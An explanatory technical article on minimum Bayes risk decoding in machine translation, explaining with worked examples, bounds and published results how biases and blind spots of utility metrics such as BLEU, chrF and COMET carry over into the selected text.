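# How expected-utility decoding passes on the biases and blind spots of its utility function, including toxic text

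## What is expected-utility decoding, and what does the utility function decide?

Expected-utility decoding chooses one text from a number of candidates drawn from a language model. It compares each candidate with the others using an automatic score, called the utility function, and outputs the candidate with the highest average. Most of the literature calls the method minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. In statistics, "risk" means expected loss, and minimising expected loss is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Most of the evidence about the method comes from machine translation. The utility function is the method's weak point, because a text can be chosen for qualities that the function wrongly rewards. A candidate that contains a slur can also win if the function doesn't penalise slurs.

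Given an input and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over texts, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks a text from it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each of them, and returns the most probable complete text it finds. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so two runs usually give different texts.

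### Why not take the most probable text?

Greedy decoding and beam search both aim, roughly, at the most probable text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search procedure that always finds that text to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, while beam search, keeping ten partial texts at a time, scored 30.3. Beam search did well partly because it so often failed to find the most probable translation.

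In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) attributed much of the problem to the decision rule. A translation model spreads its probability over a very large number of possible translations, so even the most probable one is improbable. For news translation between English and German, 1,000 samples together covered only 6.9 to 9.1% of the probability. The samples were mostly reasonable and resembled human translations in length and vocabulary. Eikema and Aziz argued that if no single translation stands out, the decoder should look for what the samples have in common.

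Goel and Byrne had used the idea for speech recognition twenty years earlier, in 2000, choosing the transcript with the smallest expected word error, according to *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026). The revived version, with 30 samples per sentence, scored slightly higher than beam search on average across six translation directions (28.8 against 28.6 on METEOR, another overlap score). It did better than beam search into Nepali and Sinhala and worse into German. METEOR was also the utility function in this test, which gives the method an advantage.

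### The rule, with a worked example

Let $h$ stand for a candidate and $\mathcal{H}$ for the candidate set. Let $r_1, \dots, r_M$ be the pseudo-references: sampled texts that stand in for the human-written reference, which nobody has when the program runs. The utility function $u(h, r)$ returns a number for how good $h$ would be if $r$ were the correct text. The decoder outputs

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} u(h, r_j).$$

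Usually the same samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) say in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that separate sets can be useful, because the pseudo-references should cover the model's distribution broadly, while the candidates only need to be good enough to output.

Suppose we sample three translations of the German sentence "Die Sitzung beginnt um neun" from a model. The utility is the share of words that two sentences have in common. The program scores every pair of translations, averages the scores for each translation, and picks the one with the highest average.

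| Candidate | against "…starts at nine" | against "…begins at nine" | against "…starts at five" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting starts at nine | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| The meeting begins at nine | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| The meeting starts at five | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

"The meeting starts at nine" wins, and a human reader would accept that choice. But the candidate with "begins" and the candidate with "five" tie at 0.80, because this utility function counts either difference as one word. "Begins" is a harmless synonym, while "five" sends people to the meeting at the wrong time.

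The result depends on what the model tends to produce as well as on what the utility function counts as agreement. If three of five samples read "starts at five", for example, the averages become 0.84 for "starts at nine", 0.72 for "begins at nine" and 0.88 for "starts at five", and the program outputs the wrong hour. The program doesn't use the model's own probabilities once it has the samples.

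The strictest possible utility function gives 1 to an identical text and 0 to everything else. A candidate's average utility is then the share of samples identical to it, so with enough samples the rule returns the most probable text. Eikema and Aziz point out that the search for the most probable text is therefore itself MBR decoding, with a utility function that hardly anyone would choose for translation. Bertsch and colleagues found the same rule in use under other names. For example, self-consistency, a technique for questions with a definite answer, is MBR decoding with exact match on the final answer as its utility function. A language model writes several chains of reasoning, and the program returns the most common final answer.

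### Reranking

Reranking, also called best-of-N, drops the comparison between samples. A score $s(x, h)$ rates each candidate on its own, given the input $x$, and the program keeps the highest:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; s(x, h).$$

Reranking takes much less computation than MBR. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 candidates per sentence. With that many candidates, MBR needs about a million comparisons per sentence, while reranking needs 1,024 ratings.

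The two procedures also treat unusual candidates differently. Under reranking, "starts at five" gets the same score whether the model produced it once or six hundred times, so an unusual candidate is rejected only if its score is low. Under MBR, a candidate that resembles none of the others usually does badly. For example, Eikema and Aziz found that when the empty string turned up at all, it turned up about once in 1,000 samples, and most utility functions would give it a very low average because it is so unlike the rest.

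### What the scores compare

Overlap scores compare the wording of a candidate with that of a reference and need no training. BLEU counts the word sequences that the two texts share and penalizes brevity, but it often misses valid paraphrases, as *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) explains. The related score chrF counts shared character sequences.

Learned reference-based metrics use a neural network to predict the rating a human would give. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built one that reads the source sentence, the candidate and a reference. They trained separate versions on direct assessment, in which raters place a translation on a continuous scale; on the amount of editing a person needs to correct the translation; and on the error marks of MQM, a scheme explained below. *BLEURT* (2020) describes a metric that compares a candidate only with a reference.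 It is based on the language model BERT, with further training on human ratings. Google's MetricX is another learned reference-based metric. The version in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) starts from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and its training began with direct-assessment scores from 2015 to 2023 collected at WMT, the yearly conference and competition on machine translation.

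Quality-estimation metrics score translations without a reference, so they suit reranking. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, built one on the COMET framework that uses only the source and the translation. CometKiwi too was trained on direct assessments, according to *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026).

Outside translation, reranking usually uses a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the score. Developers train the model on human preferences, typically choices between two responses to the same prompt.

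### One pool, several scores

Keeping the candidates fixed shows how much the choice of score matters. In *MBRS*, a paper on a software library for MBR decoding, Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) sampled 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence from one model and used different scores to select from the same pool. They then evaluated the selected translations against human references, except when using CometKiwi, which doesn't need them.

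| How the program chose | BLEU | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with BLEU | 25.6 | 52.9 | 75.2 | 73.7 |
| MBR with chrF | 24.4 | 54.2 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi | 22.5 | 51.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 |

BLEU, chrF and CometKiwi scores are each highest when that same metric is used to choose the translations. COMET, which is closely related to CometKiwi, rises along with it. Beam search with the same model scored 25.1 on BLEU and 77.3 on COMET. Compared with beam search, choosing by BLEU raised BLEU by half a point and lowered COMET by two, while choosing by CometKiwi raised COMET by nearly five points and lowered BLEU by 2.6. These figures don't show which translations people would prefer, because they are all automatic scores.

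### Bias, blind spots and MQM

A score has a *bias* when it systematically rewards a feature that human judges would reward less or not at all, which pushes the choice in a particular direction. Bertsch and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, give the example that MBR decoding with BLEU tends to pick shorter sentences. A score has a *blind spot* when some kind of error changes it little or not at all. Their example is COMET, which is so insensitive to wrong names and numbers that MBR decoding with COMET lets more of them through. A blind spot only removes a reason to reject a candidate, so the choice then depends on whatever else the score responds to.

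Both definitions need a human judgement to measure against, and for translation the usual one is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators read each segment in its document, mark up to five errors and label each with a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A segment too garbled to pick out individual errors scores 25. Scores are averaged over raters and run from 0 to 25, with lower being better. "Starts at five" would presumably add 5 points and "begins at nine" none. In the study, human translations from English into German averaged between 0.75 and 1.41, and the best machine system averaged 2.02.

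MQM raters disagree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which is still higher than under simpler rating schemes.

The simpler schemes matter because learned metrics were trained on them. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) notes that direct assessment remains the most abundant source of training data. Freitag and colleagues found that WMT's ratings, many of them by crowd workers, ranked translation systems quite differently from MQM and undervalued human translations. They were surprised to find that some automatic metrics agreed with MQM better than crowd workers did. A learned metric can evidently be better than crowd workers' ratings, but it still predicts what raters would say, so it can learn little about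 errors that raters seldom noticed or seldom saw in the training data.

### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

MBR decoding takes too much computation to have become routine, but researchers continue to find uses for it. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, used it to combine the outputs of several language models that return only text, without probabilities. They also used the expected utility to decide when a system should decline to answer. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, applied the method during training. They rewarded a model for texts with a high average BLEURT score against its other samples, so that afterwards it needed to generate only one text instead of many. On translation, summarisation and a Japanese test of social bias, this often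 matched or beat ordinary MBR decoding. A fault in the utility function would then presumably end up in the model's weights, and switching to another utility function when generating text would not remove it.

Some translation teams are replacing the learned metrics. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generated eight candidates at a time, had a large language model compare them in pairs, and chose the one with the best win-loss record. Like MBR decoding, this method scores each candidate by summing over comparisons with the others, but it treats the others as rivals rather than as stand-ins for the correct translation.

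Wu and colleagues made the change because of a test on about 400 passages, each with eight translations drawn from as many as 18 systems and scored by human experts. The quality-estimation metrics ranked the experts' favourite first in 11 to 18% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The best metric's rank correlation with the experts was 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The language model they chose as judge scored 22.4 and 30.6. The translations came from different strong systems, so the result may not carry over to samples from a single model. But it suggests that when all the candidates are good, the learned score's choice among them has little to do with quality as people see it. Language-model judges are also biased, towards one position in the pair. For translations into Chinese, swapping the two candidates changed the verdict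 of the chosen judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 13.5% of comparisons, and that of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in about half.

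## How does a fault in the score become a fault in the chosen text?

An error in the score does harm only if it changes which candidate comes first. To see when that happens, split the score of a candidate $h$ into three parts:

$$S(h) = q(h) + b(h) + \varepsilon(h)$$

Here $q(h)$ is the quality that human judges would give the text, on the scale of the score. The systematic error $b(h)$ is the error that would remain in the score even if the program drew unlimited samples. The noise $\varepsilon(h)$ depends on which pseudo-references the program drew, and it averages to zero.

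A worse candidate $h_2$ beats a better candidate $h_1$ when its advantage in error exceeds its deficit in quality:

$$[b(h_2) + \varepsilon(h_2)] - [b(h_1) + \varepsilon(h_1)] > q(h_1) - q(h_2)$$

Suppose people would rate two translations 0.80 and 0.76. The score is accurate for the first but 0.06 too high for the second, perhaps because the second is shorter. The second then scores 0.82, and the program outputs the worse translation. The better one would still win if the score were 0.06 too high for both, or if the second deserved only 0.50 and scored 0.56. So errors in the score matter most among candidates of similar quality, and a good model produces many of those.

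Blind spots fit the same scheme. A translation that gives the wrong hour has a lower $q$, but its score doesn't drop, so $b$ is positive and as large as the missing penalty.

### What more samples can fix

Averaging over more pseudo-references reduces the noise. If a candidate's utility varies between pseudo-references with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over $M$ of them has a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.05 with four pseudo-references and 0.01 with 100. The systematic error is 0.06 in both cases.

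More sampling can make the outcome worse, because it averages out the noise that sometimes lets the better translation win. In the example, the worse translation scores 0.02 higher on average. If the noise is normal and independent for the two candidates, the worse one is chosen about 61% of the time with four pseudo-references, 92% with 100 and 99.8% with 400.

Reranking has no pseudo-references and therefore no noise of this kind. A fixed metric gives the same candidate the same wrong score every time.

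Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, worked out how much the decoder can lose. Let $u_h(y)$ be the average utility of a text $y$ against the references that humans would write, and let $y^*$ be the text for which this average is highest. The decoder draws $n$ samples, uses them as both candidates and pseudo-references, and outputs $\hat{y}$. Its regret is the difference $u_h(y^*) - u_h(\hat{y})$, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. If the decoder has the true utility function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

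$$\text{Regret} \le 3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \tfrac{36}{n}\sqrt{d\log d} + 2\,\mathrm{WD}(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}}).$$

The utility function represents each text as a vector with $d$ dimensions. WD is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of human-written and model-written texts. It measures the least movement of probability between texts needed to turn one distribution into the other, with each move weighted by how much the swap could change the utility. The first two terms shrink as $n$ grows, but the third doesn't. If the model usually writes "five" where a human would write "nine", most of its samples will still contain "five" even if we draw a thousand.

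A second bound covers a decoder that has only an imperfect substitute for the true utility function:

$$\text{Regret} \le 4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|D|}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + 2d\,\alpha_{\text{err}}$$

$|D|$ is the number of human-written texts in the training data. Ichihara and colleagues assume here that the model simply reproduces the distribution of those texts, which is why a term in $|D|$ takes the place of the Wasserstein distance. The last term is the error of the utility function. $\alpha_{\text{err}}$ is the largest distance, over the sampled texts, between the vector that the true function assigns to a text and the vector that the substitute assigns. Increasing $n$ doesn't shrink this term. Because $\alpha_{\text{err}}$ is a maximum over the samples, adding samples can only leave it unchanged or raise it. (The proof ends with the sum of two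 such distances and no factor $d$, so the published bound seems looser than necessary.)

The bound is of little use for predicting the loss. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 samples, the sampling term alone is 0.69 out of a maximum of 1, and it falls to 0.07 only with 10,000 samples. The proof also requires the utility to be an inner product of two vectors, and Ichihara and colleagues note that COMET and MetricX don't meet this requirement. An upper limit on the loss also doesn't prove that any loss occurs. The two translations above show that one can, because with enough samples the decoder chooses the worse translation, and more samples don't remove the resulting loss of 0.04.

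### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

MBR decoding averages many comparisons, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Aspects of Bias and Diversity in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, made this exact with an identity from the theory of ensembles. For one candidate, let $\hat{u}$ be the human rating, $u_j$ the utility against pseudo-reference $j$, and $\bar{u}$ the average utility. Then

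$$(\hat{u} - \bar{u})^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} (\hat{u} - u_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} (\bar{u} - u_j)^2.$$

They call the first term on the right "bias" and the second "diversity". "Bias" here means the average squared error of the individual comparisons, whether they err high or low, not a systematic preference for some feature.

If the translation that people would rate 0.76 has utilities of 0.72, 0.82 and 0.92 against three pseudo-references, its average utility is 0.82. The bias term is 0.0103 and the diversity term is 0.0067. The difference is 0.0036, the square of the 0.06 gap between the average utility and the human rating. If all three utilities were 0.82, the bias term would be only 0.0036, but the diversity term would be zero, so the final error would be the same. Diversity removes only the part of the error on which the comparisons disagree, so any error they all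 share remains in full.

Kamigaito and colleagues conclude that it is hard to reduce bias and increase diversity at the same time. As each comparison gets closer to the human rating, the comparisons also get closer to each other, so diversity falls along with bias. They recommend adding diversity, for example by averaging several copies of a metric trained from different random starting points. This improved results in their experiments on translation, summarisation and image captioning, though they used COMET both to choose the translations and to evaluate them. Copies trained on the same ratings would presumably share any errors in those ratings, which averaging can't remove.

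In addition, the identity concerns the accuracy of each score, while the decoder's choice depends only on the order of the scores. Raising every candidate's score by 0.06 would usually change the squared error without changing the choice.

### The optimizer's curse

So far the error belonged to a particular candidate. With many candidates, choosing the highest score favours whichever ones the score happens to overrate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average.

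*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error. Since the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's error is zero on average, so the chosen option's error must be zero or more on average.

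Smith and Winkler found that the overestimate averages 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options of equal value with independent normal errors, and 1.54 for ten such options. It shrinks when the options differ more. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54. The article originally gave this average as 0.22, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation.

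The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks that option. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so on average there is no overestimate. In MBR decoding, the candidates are scored against the same pseudo-references, so they will share some errors. But a bias toward short texts raises some candidates' scores and lowers others', and choosing the highest score favors the candidates whose scores it raises.

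Part of the winning candidate's high score is likely to be error. Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's quality and an error, that the two are independent and normal with the same standard deviation, and that the program picks the highest of 100 scores. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and the scores have a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of quality alone, so the winner's score averages 3.55 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Because quality and error have equal spread, each contributes half of that on average. The winner is therefore about 1.77 standard deviations better than the average candidate, and its score overestimates its quality by the same amount.

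| Candidates | Winner's score | True gain | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

If the spread of the error is twice that of quality, the true gain with 100 candidates drops to 1.12 and the overestimate rises to 4.49. A decoder can therefore choose better texts while its score greatly exaggerates the improvement.

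In this model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so expected quality never falls as $N$ grows. It can fall if the highest-scoring texts are an exception. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is a defective text that is three standard deviations worse than the average candidate but scores higher than any other text. With ten candidates, the pool rarely contains a defective text, and the chosen text is expected to be 1.05 standard deviations better than an average sample. With 100 candidates, the expected gain is 1.32. With 1,000 candidates, the pool contains at least one defective text 63% of the time, and the expected result is 1.05 standard deviations *below* an average sample. Researchers have measured this kind of rise and fall with reward models.

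Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the model above, this halves every score's distance from the average. The adjusted score is an unbiased forecast of quality, but the candidates stay in the same order, so the output doesn't change. The correction changes the choice only if the program has information that some candidates' scores are less reliable than others'. Ben-Haim raises a more basic difficulty, which is that someone has to supply the probability distributions.

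### Length

*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) reported the first experiments aimed directly at inherited bias. Beam search was known to produce translations that are too short and to overuse common words, and Eikema and Aziz had attributed both faults to searching for the most probable text. Müller and Sennrich tested whether MBR decoding avoids them. They trained translation models for several language pairs, drew between 5 and 100 samples per sentence, and chose among the samples using different versions of BLEU, chrF and METEOR. They ran each MBR experiment twice to see how much the result depended on which samples were drawn.

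The versions of chrF make a particularly clean test because they differ in one number. Precision $P$ is the share of the candidate's character sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the candidate. chrF combines them as

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

so that a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. Leaving out a doubtful word tends to raise precision, while adding one can raise recall. A low $\beta$ should therefore favour short texts and a high $\beta$ long ones. These were the mean lengths, in tokens:

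| Text | German–French | Azerbaijani–English |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 20.19 | 15.54 |
| Single random samples | 19.99 | 15.15 |
| Beam search, adjusted for length | 19.62 | 14.45 |
| MBR with chrF-0.5 | 18.02 | 12.99 |
| MBR with chrF-1 | 19.40 | 14.16 |
| MBR with BLEU (smoothed) | 19.55 | 14.41 |
| MBR with METEOR | 20.38 | 15.29 |
| MBR with chrF-2 | 20.89 | 15.88 |
| MBR with chrF-3 | 21.93 | 16.92 |

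In German–French, the samples were only 1% shorter than the references, but selecting with chrF-0.5 made the translations 11% too short, and selecting with chrF-3 made them 9% too long. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the utility function. The effect was smaller for short sentences. In Belarusian–Russian, where references averaged 8.41 tokens, the outputs averaged between 8.08 and 8.45, and even those selected with chrF-2 were slightly short.

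Müller and Sennrich then tried to remove the bias by making the utility function symmetric, scoring each pair of samples in both directions and taking the harmonic mean. With chrF-2 and METEOR, the chosen translations were no longer too long but became too short, at 19.40 tokens in German–French for both metrics. With BLEU, the length barely changed, from 19.55 to 19.53.

Every symmetric version of chrF gave exactly the same length as chrF-1 because each one is equal to chrF-1. Swapping the two texts swaps precision and recall, and the harmonic mean of $F_\beta$ and its swapped counterpart is $2PR/(P+R)$, which is $F_1$, for any $\beta$. The fix therefore still favours short translations, as chrF-1 does in this setting. This is plausibly because words on which the samples disagree have few matches under any overlap score, so a sample with fewer such words has an advantage.

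In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) gave each direction its own weight instead of averaging the two equally. They also added weights for how well each candidate and each pseudo-reference scores overall. They tried nine values for each of the four weights on translation between English and German, Japanese and Chinese, with 256 candidates per sentence. More weight on the reverse direction lowered the results with BLEU and chrF, and mostly with COMET too, but raised them with BERTScore, which matches words by their vectors instead of their spelling. The pattern depended much more on the utility function than on the task.

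Weights tuned on the 2022 English–German test set raised chrF on the 2023 set only slightly, from 50.05 to 50.18. Sakai and colleagues evaluated the outputs with the same metrics they had used to select them and didn't report output lengths, so the experiment doesn't show whether balancing the directions better would remove a length bias. It does suggest that no single correction for direction will suit every utility function.

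### Length in learned metrics

Overlap scores can favour some lengths because their formulas count words. Learned metrics have no such formula, but they can learn a similar bias from their training data. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) define length bias as the average difference between a metric's score and the true quality, for translations of a given length. They tested quality-estimation metrics for this bias in two ways.

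In the first experiment, they joined consecutive passages from professionally edited translations that they treated as error-free. Each passage was one or two sentences long. Going from one passage to five should not change the quality, but scores from all six metrics fell in every language pair. On a 100-point scale, where one minor MQM error corresponds to 4 points, MetricX-24 scores dropped by 4 to 8 points and CometKiwi scores by 1.5 to 5.6.

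That penalty needn't affect decoding much. All the candidates for a sentence translate the same source, so a penalty for long sources falls on them about equally and cancels. The second experiment is closer to what a decoder does. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase translations, and they kept 1,759 pairs in which the two translations differed in length but two professional annotators both judged them equal in quality. An unbiased metric should prefer the shorter translation half the time.

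| Metric | Shorter preferred, from English | Shorter preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The learned metrics tend to favour short translations, though not in every language. CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 75.7% of pairs from Japanese into English but in only 41.8% from English into German. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 100 pairs. Gemini tended to favour longer translations, so a team that replaces a learned metric with a language-model judge might replace a bias towards short translations with a bias towards long ones. Two smaller language models in the same test were close to neutral.

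Zhang and colleagues measured preferences between pairs, not a decoder's output, so the effect on selected translations is an inference. A bias of a few percentage points would matter little in choosing between a good translation and a bad one, but it could decide the choice among many candidates of nearly equal quality, as the 0.06 did in the first example.

They traced the penalty in the first experiment to the training data of MetricX-24, in which long translations without errors are rare, so the metric learned to associate length with errors. Larger versions were no less biased. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length weakened the penalty for passages longer than three segments, but they reported this only for the joined passages, not for the choice between paraphrases. The penalty was also weaker in versions of MetricX that take a reference as input, plausibly because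 the reference indicates how long the translation should be. In MBR decoding, pseudo-references could also indicate this if the model's samples have the right length.

### Common words

Müller and Sennrich also compared how often common and rare words appeared in the translations. Random samples used both about as often as the training data did. Beam search overused common words, and MBR decoding fell in between.

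Müller and Sennrich explain that rare words appear in few samples, so a candidate that contains one matches few of them. Suppose 60 of 100 samples translate an adjective as "big", and the other 40 are split evenly among "sizeable", "hefty", "bulky" and "massive". If the samples are otherwise alike, a candidate with "big" always has the highest average score. Over many such sentences, random sampling would produce "big" 60% of the time and MBR decoding 100% of the time. This happens even if every individual comparison is fair, as long as the utility function gives no credit for a synonym.

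Outputting a random sample instead reproduced word frequencies most faithfully but gave the worst translations. A utility function that recognises synonyms should reduce the problem, but Müller and Sennrich tested only overlap scores and left learned metrics such as COMET to later work.

### When consensus helps

The same tendency to choose typical outputs also removes some serious errors. Translation models sometimes copy the source sentence instead of translating it, especially if the training data contains such copies. Müller and Sennrich added copies to the training data in proportions from 0.1% to 50%. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, about 50% of beam-search outputs were copies, compared with less than 10% of MBR outputs. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data, MBR decoding beat beam search by a large margin, more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic–German.

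Beam search does badly here because a copy is one exact text, whereas correct translations come in many wordings. If the model copies 10% of the time, the copy is far more probable than any single translation. In MBR decoding, similar translations raise each other's average utility. Suppose two translations of a sentence have a utility of 0.5 against each other, two copies have 1, and a copy and a translation have 0.05. With 10 copies among 100 samples, a copy averages about 0.15 and a translation about 0.46, so MBR decoding chooses a translation.

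The protection fails before copies become a majority. With these numbers, they win at about a third of the samples, because they match each other perfectly and the translations don't. An error that the model makes often, and always in the same words, can therefore outscore good translations that are more numerous but varied.

Hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source, usually differ from the other samples and from each other. Müller and Sennrich trained a German–English model on medical texts and tested it on software documentation, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its chrF-2 score against the human reference was below 0.01. MBR decoding produced fewer hallucinations than beam search or random sampling, and scored higher than beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains. On familiar material, its score approached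 that of beam search as the number of samples grew but did not exceed it.

These results also qualify the optimizer's curse. In the earlier calculation, a rare defective text ruined the output once the pool was large enough, because its score didn't depend on the others in the pool. Under MBR decoding with an overlap score, such a text would have to resemble the other candidates to be chosen. Müller and Sennrich indeed found that quality rose steadily up to 100 samples, as measured by automatic metrics closely related to the utility functions. A learned utility function may give weaker protection. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and others that found "universal" translations that score well because of weaknesses in BLEURT.

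The score also measures agreement among samples over the whole sentence. A copy or a hallucination scores low because nearly every word differs from the other samples. A candidate that matches the others except for one wrong number keeps most of its average score. For example, "The meeting starts at five" came within 0.07 of winning.

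## What happens to errors the score cannot see?

An overlap score penalizes a wrong number about as much as any other word that doesn't match. A learned metric's penalty depends on what the network learned from human ratings, and it can be close to zero. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) measured this penalty for two early versions of COMET and counted the wrong numbers and names that reached the output.

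They trained a translation model for each direction between German and English, drew 100 samples per sentence, and used these as both candidates and pseudo-references. The test data were about 1,000 sentences per direction from WMT 2021, each with two human translations. Of the two COMET versions, wmt20-comet-da was trained on direct assessments and wmt21-comet-mqm on MQM scores. COMET also takes the source sentence as input, so its input always included the correct number.

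One of the German sentences is about someone called Green, who left a band in 1970. MBR decoding with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words, chose "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." With COMET it chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." Amrhein and Sennrich found several choices like this even though most of the samples had the correct number, because COMET's score hardly depended on whether the numbers matched.

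They counted such errors with a program that extracts the numbers from each translation and compares them with the source. A score of 100 means that all numbers match. Correct translations can also lose points, for example when "3 pm" becomes "15:00", so they checked every flagged number by hand. The last column gives the share of numbers that were really wrong, with both directions combined.

| How the translation was chosen | Number match, German–English | Number match, English–German | Genuine errors |
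|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.2 | 93.5 | – |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | – |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with wmt20-comet-da | 90.3 | 89.1 | 7.2% |
| MBR with wmt21-comet-mqm | 82.4 | 77.1 | 16.6% |

With the MQM-trained version, one number in six was wrong, so training on more careful human ratings didn't fix the blind spot. Names of people followed a similar pattern. In English–German, names matched the human reference 62.4% of the time with chrF++ and 54.2% with wmt20-comet-da, compared with 70.0% for beam search.

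We can't tell from these counts whether COMET favoured wrong numbers or was merely insensitive to them. A score unaffected by numbers would select wrong ones at the rate the model samples them, and the comparison doesn't include randomly picked samples to measure that rate.

### The sensitivity test

Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much a single error costs. The idea is to hold the pseudo-references fixed and change one thing in a candidate:

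1. Take the human translation as the candidate and compute its average score against the 100 samples.
2. Make one edit to a number in it: add, delete or replace a digit, or swap in a different number.
3. Score the edited version against the same 100 samples and record the change.
4. Do the same with names and with ordinary nouns, editing letters instead of digits, and average the changes over all sentences.

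Editing a number lowered the wmt20-comet-da score by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.068 for a name and 0.232 for a noun. The gap was widest for the smallest edits. Replacing one digit lowered the score by 0.024 in German–English and 0.011 in English–German, while replacing one letter in a noun lowered it by 0.270 and 0.180. The penalty for a typo was therefore 11 to 16 times as large as for a wrong digit, although readers can usually understand a word with a typo and have no way to notice a wrong year.

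Large errors did lower the score. A sentence unrelated to the source lowered it by 1.277 in German–English and 1.560 in English–German. But exchanging one human translation for the other, which shouldn't matter much, moved the score up or down by 0.111 on average, several times the drop caused by a wrong digit.

This explains how a translation with a wrong number can outscore a correct one. Suppose differences in wording shift the scores of equally good translations by normally distributed amounts, centred on zero and with an average size of 0.111. If a wrong digit lowers the score by 0.024, a translation with that error would outscore a correct translation in different words about 43% of the time. A translation with a typo that lowers the score by 0.270 would do so about 3% of the time.

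COMET had done better in an earlier test at WMT 2021, where it mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich object that a decoder seldom has to choose between a perfect translation and a copy that differs in only one respect. Even a tiny penalty for an error is enough to rank two otherwise identical texts correctly, but when the candidates are worded differently, the penalty also has to be larger than the effect of the wording on the score.

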